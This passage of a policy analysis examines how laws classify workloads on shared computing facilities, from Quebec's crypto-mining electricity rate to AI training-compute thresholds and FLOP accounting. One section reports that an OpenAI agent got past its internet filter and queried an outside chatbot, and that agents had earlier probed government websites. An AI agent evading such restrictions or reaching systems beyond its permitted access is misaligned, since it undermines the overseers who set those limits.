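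In November 2022, New York imposed a two-year moratorium that stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing new air permits to power plants that burned carbon-based fuel and supplied electricity directly to proof-of-work cryptocurrency mines. The agency also could not renew an existing permit if the renewal would let the mine use more electricity. The law did not affect mines that bought their power from the grid or used a method other than proof of work to validate transactions.

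The agency could enforce the moratorium when a power plant applied for a permit, so it did not have to monitor each computer. The moratorium would not have covered a gas plant that supplied AI servers instead of a cryptocurrency mine, even if the plant's emissions were identical, though its ordinary air permit would still have applied. The moratorium expired in November 2024.

In December 2022, British Columbia's government paused new cryptocurrency mining connections to BC Hydro, the public electricity company, for 18 months. This stopped 21 projects that had requested a total of 1,403 megawatts (MW). Conifex Timber, a forestry company that planned to build mines, challenged the pause in court, arguing that the government had no power to discriminate against miners in this way. The province's Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 2024 and accepted that the government could treat miners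 as a distinct group of electricity users.

The province later extended the pause and in 2025 announced that it would make the ban on new connections permanent. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public electricity company, described the new system in *Nouveau tarif CD applicable aux centres de données* (2026). From 2026, British Columbia reserves 300 MW for AI data centres and 100 MW for other data centres, and companies bid for the power at auction. Miners cannot bid, so whether a developer can compete for power depends on what it plans to run in its building.

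### Quebec's rate for blockchain use

Quebec has the most detailed of these rules. By June 2018, prospective customers had requested more than 18,000 MW from Hydro-Québec, according to Mondaq's *Hydro-Québec's New Framework for Digital Currency Miners*. The utility asked the province's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, to create a separate customer class for blockchain use, and the Régie did so in April 2019.

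According to Langlois' *Cryptocurrency Mining*, Hydro-Québec also asked for a price that would deter existing customers from switching to cryptocurrency mining. Otherwise, an old factory with a large connection could have been converted to mining without waiting in the queue for new power.

The resulting tariff is called Rate CB. Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026) sets out its current wording next to proposed changes. The rate covers electricity used to run computer equipment "dedicated to cryptographic calculations", in particular those that validate blockchain transactions. The installed capacity for this use must be at least 50 kilowatts (kW), enough for about fifteen modern mining machines. The rate applies to customers who mine or maintain a cryptocurrency system for payment.

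Each customer has an authorised level of demand. Under the current terms, large customers pay 4.324 cents (Canadian) per kilowatt-hour (kWh) within that level and 18.767 cents for consumption "above or other than" it. They also pay a monthly charge for peak demand. Hydro-Québec can order a mine, with two hours' notice, to cut its power to 5 per cent of its recent peak for up to 300 hours a year. Any electricity the mine uses above that limit during an order costs $1 per kWh, so a 10 MW mine that ignored the order would pay about $9,500 an hour.

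These prices are the main sanction, but a new mine also needs permission to start. According to Hydro-Québec's *Rate CB*, the provincial government must authorise any blockchain project of 50 kW or more. For other new projects and additional loads, the threshold for ministerial authorisation is 5 MW, a hundred times higher.

The meter measures how much power a customer uses, but the rate has no procedure for measuring which calculations the machines perform. The rate works partly because most bitcoin mines use chips designed only for bitcoin mining, so an inspector who sees racks of them can be fairly sure what they do. Hardware was weaker evidence for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, which people mined on ordinary GPUs until it abandoned proof of work in 2022. The definition is also weak for mixed sites, because an owner could say that a general-purpose machine is not "dedicated" to anything.

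In February 2026 Hydro-Québec asked the Régie to approve higher prices for cryptocurrency mines and a new rate for data centres with at least 5 MW of authorised power. The company said mines should pay more because they use a lot of energy and bring Quebec fewer economic benefits. It proposed to define a data centre as a physical site that groups computing and telecommunications equipment for storing, processing or distributing data securely. Read literally, that definition would also cover many mines, so the narrower definition in Rate CB would have to take precedence.

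The proposed mining prices are exactly one and a half times the proposed data-centre prices. For a 10 MW site that runs constantly for a 30-day month, the bills before tax, credits and transitional discounts would be roughly as follows:

| Use of the site | Current prices | Proposed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised mining | $477,000 | $1,431,000 |
| Mining without authorisation | $1,517,000 | $4,091,000 |
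| Another kind of data centre, such as one for AI | $477,000 | $954,000 |

An authorised mine now pays the same prices as other large customers, and its main disadvantage is the risk of interruption. Under the proposal, its owner would save about $477,000 a month by passing the mine off as an ordinary data centre. Hydro-Québec would then need better evidence of what customers run.

The Quebec government had supported the changes with two decrees, which the province's Superior Court annulled on 26 October 2026. Droit-inc's *Jusqu’où Québec peut-il guider la Régie de l’énergie?* (2026) reports that the law allows the government to tell the Régie about its economic, social and environmental concerns. The judge found that the government had gone further by setting a minimum mining price in one decree and a method of calculating data-centre prices in the other, both of which were for the Régie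 to decide.

The judge did not object to treating mining as a separate use. She rejected the miners' claim that the government had acted for an improper purpose, and accepted that it could try to limit electricity use by industries whose benefits it considered modest. But she found that the data-centre decree discriminated between customers, because no other group had ever paid the cost of new supplies from its first kilowatt-hour. Her objection was therefore partly about price, and could come up again in the Régie's own decision.

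Hydro-Québec is still seeking the higher rates, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026). The regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, lists further hearings for December 2026 in its docket, *Liste des pièces du projet R-4333-2026* (2026).

### When a mine turns to AI

This change of use is already happening. The mining company Keel Infrastructure (2026), formerly Bitfarms, told the Régie in April that it would gradually move from mining to data centres for AI and high-performance computing. Decoder.ca's *Quebec Megawatts Move to Data Centres* (2026) reports that the company is converting eight sites in Quebec with a combined 170 MW.

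Rate CB should no longer apply once a site stops mining, because its electricity no longer goes to blockchain use. At current prices, a large site would pay about the same as before but would no longer face that rate's interruptions. Under the proposed prices, it would pay a third less than if it kept mining, but still twice today's bill.

It is less clear whether the owner can keep the power allocated for mining. Quebec requires ministerial authorisation for any new project or additional load of 5 MW or more. Converting a mine without increasing its electricity use adds no load, but the government could reasonably call it a new project. Rate CB has no procedure for conversions. If owners could keep their allocation automatically, a mining permit would become a way around the queue for AI power, much like the factory connections that worried Hydro-Québec in 2018.

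A site that is only partly converted from mining to AI can remain on the mining rate. Rate CB applies to a contract under which electricity goes "in whole or in part" to blockchain use, if at least 50 kW of equipment is for mining. If an owner converts 9 MW of a 10 MW site to AI and leaves 1 MW of mining on the same contract, the whole contract still falls under Rate CB. On a strict reading, the higher price for consumption "other than" the authorised amount might even apply to the AI servers' consumption. Separate contracts and meters would avoid the problem, but only if each type of equipment stays in its own part of the building.

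To convert a bitcoin mine to AI work, the owner usually has to replace the mining machines, because bitcoin chips cannot train or run an AI model. AI servers also need faster networks and often better cooling. The conversion takes months, and an inspector can see the deliveries. A GPU cluster can switch between workloads much faster, so the success of mining rules is weak evidence that a rule on its workloads could be enforced.

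New York also has a rule that applies regardless of what the computers are used for. Hydro-Québec's February filing describes Rider A, which the state approved in 2018 to let some utilities charge more for unusually dense loads. It covers customers whose demand exceeds 300 kW and who use more than 250 kWh per square foot in a year. Cryptocurrency mines and data centres can both qualify, and a mine that switched to AI would normally stay covered. The utility needs only a meter and a floor plan to apply the rule. This is reasonable if the aim is to recover the cost of electricity, but a regulator concerned about AI training could not detect it from the floor area.

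### Hybrid entities in health-privacy law

American health-privacy rules deal with mixed activities differently, by making an organisation mark the boundary between them in advance. The rules cover health insurers, most healthcare providers and certain companies that process medical claims, so a university with a clinic could have to apply them to its history department too.

Sections 164.103 and 164.105 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations let such an organisation become a "hybrid entity". It designates the parts that do healthcare work, and most of the duties then apply only to those parts. The designation must include every part that would be covered if it were a separate company, and any internal units that handle health information for those parts. The organisation must keep a record of the designation for at least six years.

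The designated part must also treat the rest of the organisation largely as a separate organisation. If the clinic could not lawfully send a patient's file to a separate company, it cannot send the file to the history department either. An employee who works for both may not use what she learns about patients at the clinic in her work for the department.

If an organisation doesn't designate its healthcare part, the rules cover the whole organisation, which gives it a reason to make the designation. A bad designation can be costly too. The University of Massachusetts Amherst had left its speech and hearing centre out of its designated healthcare part when malware infected a computer there and exposed the records of 1,670 people. The university paid $650,000 in 2016 to settle with the federal health department.

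### Why some of the lines lasted

The FCC's 1971 test for hybrid services depended on how much of a service was data processing. Each new processor in a terminal or switch could change that proportion, and the FCC then had to reconsider the service's status. The 1980 test survived such changes because it depended on what the customer received, and a carrier could add computers without altering that. It became unstable only when companies combined services so closely that the FCC could no longer agree on what the product was.

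Quebec's definition of mining has also been stable. The 2026 proposal keeps the 50 kW threshold and the main coverage clause from Hydro-Québec's *Rate for Cryptographic Use Applied to Blockchains* (2021), although the prices have changed a lot. But that stability depends on miners using specialised machines. In the example cluster, a rule about equipment "dedicated to" training would cover the 6,000 chips that train all day and probably miss the 1,000 that train only at night.

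Under the hybrid-entity approach, the cluster's owner could designate 7,000 chips as training machines and keep the university's 1,000 and the 2,000 that only serve a finished model outside the rule. The night shift would then need no separate legal treatment, but the serving tenant would have to accept training duties for 1,000 chips that it uses all day for other work. It might decide the income from lending them out was not worth the trouble.

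None of these approaches settles how to classify a truly mixed job, such as Reflection's reinforcement-learning run, which combined inference and training. The FCC's staff and commissioners faced much the same problem fifty years ago with a terminal.

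## Deciding which workloads a rule covers

Most laws on advanced AI rely on a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which extra duties apply. The reason is partly historical. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that companies had for several years made models more capable mainly by training them with more data and computation, and that regulators could track the chips and electricity this required. But a threshold alone does not determine who has to do what. Lawmakers have attached duties to models, clusters and companies, and the choice matters a good deal in a shared facility.

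### What the existing thresholds attach to

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report large clusters, based on what the machines could do at full speed, even if nobody was training a model on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the limits for clusters as 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and networking of 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, so neither requirement is in force.

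The European Union's AI Act applies its threshold to the model. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

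California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, places its duties on developers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It has further duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

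These state laws may not last in their present form. The Hoover Institution lists two federal executive orders on AI. One, from December 2025, seeks to override state regulation, and the other, from June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and scope.

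At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the training tenant's 152,000 chip-hours a day in the example cluster come to about 2.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If the tenant spends all of this on one model, the thresholds apply as follows:

| Threshold | What it attaches to | Status | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Executive Order 14110 | Model | Revoked | The model crosses it after about 15 months |
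| 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, Executive Order 14110 | Cluster | Revoked | The cluster stays outside, at a tenth of the limit |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, EU AI Act | Model | In force | The model crosses it after about 46 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Senate Bill 53 | Developer | In force | The tenant is covered from the start if it plans to exceed the limit |

The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds greatly affects how many models they cover. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024, about 20 known models appeared to be above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and none above 10<sup>26</sup>.

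A cumulative threshold also creates a problem of timing. The tenant's machines do the same work on day 10 as on day 50, but the model doesn't pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP until day 50. Lawmakers therefore look at the developer's plans. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will do so. The cluster's owner can count the hours it has rented out, but it doesn't know how long the tenant intends to continue or whether the tenant began training the model on another company's machines.

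### Where training begins and ends

Training is easy to recognise when a developer feeds a fixed collection of text into a new model, but harder when a developer runs a model to produce training data for that model or another one.

The most detailed official answer is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). An annex, in which the European Commission (2025) explains how to estimate training compute, uses two definitions. For ordinary general-purpose models, only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates counts. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, providers should as a rule count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to its capabilities. They apply that wider definition as follows:

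| Activity | Must the provider count it towards 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Initial training, and the provider's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the provider merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluating a model or testing its safeguards | No |
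| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores outputs | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

**Synthetic data** is training data produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them to find the ten. It doesn't count the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since a provider may be unable to tell that data from other data on the internet.

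Whether an inference job counts therefore depends on what the developer does with the results. While the job was running, a cloud company could not tell whether it counted. In the example, the serving tenant could use the same chips, model and software to answer the public by day and to write training material in the evening. Developers also rarely use a generated dataset whole, so they may struggle to trace which computation contributed to which model.

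**Reinforcement learning** combines inference and training in one job. Under the narrow definition, a regulator might count only the fifth or so of Reflection's GPUs that updated the model, and ignore those that produced the attempts it learned from. The Commission's annex does not mention such attempts by name, but the wider definition and the annex's treatment of discarded synthetic data both suggest counting them. That is surely better, because the attempts have no purpose other than training, and a developer could otherwise leave most of the job's computation out of its total.

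**Distillation** means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher. The student can reach similar capabilities with much less training of its own. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume reusing a model this way can reduce the training compute a developer needs by a factor of up to about ten. A student trained with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could then count as if it had taken 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the European threshold.

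The Commission leaves out the teacher model's training, though the teacher's outputs can count as synthetic data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for including the teacher, and warns that developers could hide large parts of their work if the rules also ignored repeated calculations and abandoned branches of development. But one teacher may have many students. If the teacher's full compute total counts towards each of them, a small company that distils a modest model could face the same duties as the company that built the teacher.

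**Fine-tuning** can make a second company responsible for a model. Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP instead. A tenant with only the example's 1,000 night-shift chips would need about 290 nights to reach that threshold.

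American drafters have treated fine-tuning differently. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost above $10 million. Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed adding the computing used for fine-tuning to the total once it exceeded 15 per cent of that used for the original training, because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 per cent at roughly that point. California's Senate Bill 53 adds the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run, however small the amount.

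Future systems may be even harder to classify. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask what would happen if models kept learning after release. If every conversation slightly changed the parameters, a chatbot service would be a training run that never ended, and nearly all of the 3,000 serving chips in the example would move into the covered category. They also ask whether a developer should count the same work twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. Legislators can answer each of these questions, but their answers may differ between states, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another.

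### Capabilities that come from inference

Even a perfect definition of training would miss some of what makes a model capable. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they usually do better with more computation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on inference than the usual optimum can typically make up for about 100 times less training. Within limits, a developer could then match a model above the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> with one trained on 10<sup>24</sup>.

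Ball and Ramakrishnan give OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, as an early example of a capable model that they think Senate Bill 1047 would almost certainly not have covered, even though it could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and a British code of practice, and finds that none of their thresholds accounts for inference. He would keep training thresholds as a first filter and add other controls on deployed systems.

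Extending the rule to inference at a shared facility would remove some of the disputes about synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but it would also cover far more customers. A training run usually involves one identifiable tenant that rents many chips for weeks, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. A drafter could limit the rule to very large inference jobs, or to inference that feeds training. The second option would again make the rule depend on what the customer intends to do with the output.

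### Four ways to word the rule

Once a drafter has defined the covered workload, the rule still has to say how much of it brings a machine or a building into scope. Suppose, for simplicity, that all training is covered. In the example cluster, 6,000 chips train all day and 1,000 train only at night. The result depends on the wording and on whether the rule applies to the site or to each server:

| The rule covers equipment used ... | Applied to the whole site | Applied to each server |
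|---|---|---|
| for any training | All 10,000 chips, all day | 7,000 chips, all day |
| primarily for training | All 10,000 chips, all day | 6,000 chips, all day |
| exclusively for training | None | 6,000 chips, all day |
| for training, but only to the extent of that use | 63 per cent of the site's chip-hours | 6,000 chips by day and 7,000 at night |

A rule that covers sites running "any" training is the hardest to evade but also the easiest to trigger by accident. A student at the university who fine-tuned a small model for an hour could bring a site with no other training under the rule. A minimum job size would prevent this, but the regulator would then have to add up jobs that a tenant had split to stay below it.

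To apply the word "primarily," a regulator must choose both a measure and a period. Training's share of the site's chip-hours might differ from its share of electricity or revenue. The night-shift chips spend a third of each day on training, so they fall outside the rule if the regulator looks at whole days and inside it if the regulator looks at each hour. The wording also lets an owner escape the rule without changing any training job. If the owner added 2,700 chips for serving, training would drop just below half of the total, and the rule would no longer cover any of the site.

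Defining a covered facility as one used "exclusively" for a certain workload works poorly, because an operator can avoid the rule by occasionally running something else. Reflection would already have fallen outside such a rule, since it sometimes used its training cluster for other work. The word is much more useful in an exemption. A rule could cover the whole cluster except for servers used exclusively for scientific simulation. The university's 1,000 chips would then be exempt, but the university would lose the exemption for any server it lent to the training tenant.

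"To the extent of" follows the wording that American law uses for companies that are common carriers for only some of their services. It suits duties that an operator can divide, such as a fee per chip-hour or a report on the computation each customer has used. The night shift would add 8,000 chip-hours to the day's total. The wording doesn't work for duties that can't be divided. An operator can't vet its technicians for only eight hours a night, and a model stolen during the day does the same harm as one stolen at night.

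A "to the extent of" rule also requires the most detailed records of the four. The regulator needs to know when each training job on a server began and ended and, if the law has a FLOP threshold, which model the job belonged to. Under an "any" rule, the regulator only needs to prove that the server ran one training job.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Companies face the same drafting problem when they restrict their own work. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) got past its internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company said it would also pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated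 Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

This restriction applied to workloads and left the machines free for other uses. Unlike the training thresholds, it covered not only training but also evaluation, which the Commission leaves out of its count, and inference when the model could use tools. That makes sense if the worry is that an agent will reach external systems while it is running, since it can do so as easily during a test as during training.

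The sentence is also ambiguous, because "with tool-use" might apply only to inference or to all three activities. If it applies to all three, OpenAI could have continued to train a model on a fixed collection of text, which involves no tools. The press reported a pause in the training of its latest models, and OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI can decide internally what its own wording means, but courts would probably have to interpret a statute with the same wording, starting with the phrase "most capable".

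### Treaties that would stop training and allow inference

Some proposed international agreements would prohibit workloads based on whether they are training or inference. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Several include limits on computation, but these limits vary widely.

Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and further training of an existing model, such as fine-tuning, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Smaller runs, down to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, could go ahead under supervision, and people could keep using existing models. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a much higher training limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and would also limit the speed at which anyone may run a model to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

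In the example cluster, the training tenant would exceed the Scher limit on the fifth day but would need more than twelve years to reach Aguirre's. The serving tenant could keep running under either proposal.

A low limit also increases the number of facilities that could exceed it. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 80 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could still control known facilities if the limit fell, but that finding hidden ones would become intractable. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s.

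For this reason, the Scher draft adds a rule about the chips themselves to its workload rule. It would first move AI chips into monitored facilities, whatever their owners used them for, and then allow or forbid particular workloads inside. If inspectors could not tell what a machine was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. This default is harsher than the one for aircraft of unclear status, which may still fly under the civil rules. The university could have to switch off its 1,000 chips because its simulations were hard to verify, even though nobody objected to them.

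### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these definitions by regulating large AI companies themselves. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The law could then require that developer to disclose risks, protect its secrets or appoint a chief risk officer, without anyone first having to decide whether a particular job was training or whether a modified model was "new".

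Their main argument is that many of the risks come from the organisation developing the AI. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might combine dozens of small models into a system more dangerous than any one of them. A rule about a single model or training run could miss all of these risks. They liken AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, rather than to drug makers, whose products mostly stay the same after they leave the factory.

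They also criticise "use-based" regulation, but they mean something different by it. Their example is a Texas bill of 2025 that would have required risk plans from businesses using AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. The bill could have applied, if read broadly, to an employer that advertised a vacancy on social media. They object that legislators cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that users can't correct dangers that arise in training. A rule on large training runs avoids both objections because it applies before anyone uses the finished model. But their criticisms of compute thresholds still apply, because such a rule needs a definition of training and may miss gains from inference.

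A company might try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the few firms at the frontier would find this hard to hide. They take more seriously the possibility that smaller companies will eventually build dangerous models. They concede that regulating the largest developers would then still be necessary but might not be enough.

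The two approaches can give very different results for the same tenant. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training tenant in the example would spend about $14 million on computing before its model crossed the European threshold, and about $110 million in a year. Unless it had large costs elsewhere, its spending would stay well below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably count this in favour of their test, since a model that costs $14 million to train is unlikely to be at the frontier. A regulator worried about how many companies could build a somewhat less advanced but still dangerous model would count it against the test.

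A company-based rule would also be easier for the cluster's owner, who could check tenants against a list of covered developers without working out what their programs do. But the owner would need to identify the companies behind resellers and subsidiaries, and the list would not cover a tenant that had never trained a large model before. Senate Bill 53 partly addresses this problem because it uses a training run to identify the developer and then regulates the developer's wider conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such designs a sensible intermediate step, although the designs still require a definition of training, which is difficult to write.

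### Regulating the whole site instead

The case for a site rule is strongest for physical security. Guards, locked rooms and staff checks protect every machine in a building, and an operator cannot sensibly apply them only while a covered workload is running. The regulator also needs much less information under a site rule, because it never has to ask tenants what they use the chips for.

But harmless customers would share the cost. If the owner passed it on in proportion to each customer's share of the chips, the university would pay a tenth. The university might move to a smaller data centre that the rule doesn't cover, which would be a reasonable outcome if one with suitable machines existed.

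Size limits for sites can also miss large training runs. The example cluster would need to be ten times larger to reach the limit in Executive Order 14110, yet it could train a model above the European threshold in under seven weeks. A developer could spread a run over several sites, each below the limit, if it accepted slower connections between them. Lowering the limit would cover more of these runs, along with many more universities and weather services.

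A legislator can set different triggers for different duties. The site's capacity could determine its physical security requirements, while the developer's size or past training runs could determine its duties to test models and report incidents. The workload would then matter mainly for reports on how much computation each training run had used. In the example, the night shift would change the figures in the training tenant's report but not the guards' hours.

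## Counting the compute of one workload on shared machines

A FLOP threshold only works if somebody can estimate how many FLOP a workload used. Data centres have no meter for this, so developers estimate it from either the machines or the model. Both methods are fairly simple when one tenant runs one job. On shared machines, somebody also has to decide how much of the total to assign to each job, and that decision can affect the estimate more than the choice of method does.

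### Estimating from the machines

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

In a worked example from the European Commission's guidelines, a developer trained a language model for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, each with a peak of 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the total is about 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If the number of chips changes during a run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. The training tenant in the example cluster would have to do this because it uses 1,000 extra chips at night.

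A chip's peak speed is typically about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, so an estimate that uses the 16-bit peak speed for an 8-bit run could be about half the true figure.

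Utilisation is harder to establish, because it varies with the model, the network and how the developer divides the work among the chips. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. One cluster could therefore do three times as much training as another with the same chips and running time.

### Estimating from the model

The architecture method counts the arithmetic the model requires. It needs the number of parameters and the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words the model processes.

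Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In a dense transformer, every parameter takes part in processing every token, at a cost of about two operations each, one multiplication and one addition. Inference involves only this forward pass. In training, the computer also works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations. This gives two formulas:

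training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A token counts each time the model trains on it. In another example, the developer trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

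Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should include only the active ones. The formula leaves out some extra work on long documents. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> from a more detailed calculation.

The two methods need different records:

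| | Hardware method | Architecture method |
|---|---|---|
| Records needed | Number and type of chips, running time, number format, utilisation | Active parameters and tokens for each stage of training |
| Who usually has them | The compute provider has the first two, the developer the rest | The developer |
| What the total includes | Everything that ran on the chips | Only the stages that the developer lists |
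| Main problem on shared machines | It can't separate jobs on the same chip | A regulator has to trust or inspect figures that developers often keep secret |

Under the Commission's guidelines, providers can use either method or a different one. They must document their assumptions, and their estimate should, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 0.99 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in good faith may therefore have used nearly 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The margin exists partly because developers often must estimate compute before training finishes.

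Erben and colleagues propose that regulators ask for both estimates and compare them. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. They suggest using the harmonic mean, a type of average that lies closer to the lower figure. If the hardware method gave 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the architecture method 0.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the European threshold, but the harmonic mean would be 0.99 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just below it. A developer would therefore gain more from understating one figure than under an ordinary average.

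The two estimates also may not be independent if the developer supplies the utilisation figure. Developers commonly calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the model processes per second and the operations each token requires. When that figure goes into the hardware formula, the number of chips, the seconds and the peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. The two estimates will then agree even if the developer has lied about the number of tokens. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as counters on the chips.

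### How other tenants change the result

Suppose all 10,000 H100s in the example cluster run for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

10,000 × 2,592,000 seconds × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.03 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

If one developer spent the whole month training one model, the model is above the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. If 30 per cent of the chip-hours served other tenants, the training total is about 0.72 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the model is below the threshold. The number of chips, the running time and the average utilisation are the same in both cases, so the result depends only on how the chip-hours are attributed. Attributing about 250 of the 10,000 chips to other tenants would be enough to bring the model below the threshold.

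By the architecture method, training a dense model with 100 billion parameters would take 0.72 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for about 12 trillion tokens, or 1.03 × 10<sup>25</sup> for about 17 trillion. A regulator who doubted that other tenants had used 30 per cent of the cluster could therefore ask for evidence of how many tokens the developer had trained on.

The figure of 0.72 × 10<sup>25</sup> also assumes that every job had the same utilisation. Inference often keeps a chip's arithmetic units less busy than training does, because the chip spends more time waiting for data. If the site averaged 40 per cent utilisation and the other tenants' jobs reached only 10 per cent, those jobs used about 0.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The training run then used 0.95 × 10<sup>25</sup>, almost a third more than the estimate based on chip-hours. Dividing the site's compute fairly between jobs requires a utilisation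 figure for the training job itself.

Chip-hours can also be a poor way to divide the FLOP within a reinforcement-learning job, though they are a reasonable way to divide the rent. Reflection used roughly four chips to generate attempts for every chip that trained the model, yet generating a token takes only a third as many operations as training on it.

### Shared chips, idle time and failed jobs

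The Commission's annex explains how to add up different periods of training but has no specific rule for a chip that runs two jobs at once. How to count each job's compute depends on how the operator shares the chip.

Compute is easier to count on a partitioned chip because each slice has its own cores. If a job uses three of a chip's seven slices, its speed can be calculated as three-sevenths of the chip's peak speed, multiplied by the utilisation of those slices.

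With time-slicing, several programs take turns on the same cores. Erben and colleagues report that operators can't currently measure a GPU's utilisation separately for each program, so a reading of 80 per cent might come mostly from a training job or mostly from the chatbot that shares its chip. If the programs use different number formats, it is also unclear which peak speed to use. They recommend assuming the smallest format, which has the highest peak speed, and accept that this may overstate the total.

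A regulator could count all of a shared chip's compute towards the covered job. An operator could avoid this by running covered and uncovered jobs on separate chips, though that might slow jobs that need to exchange data.

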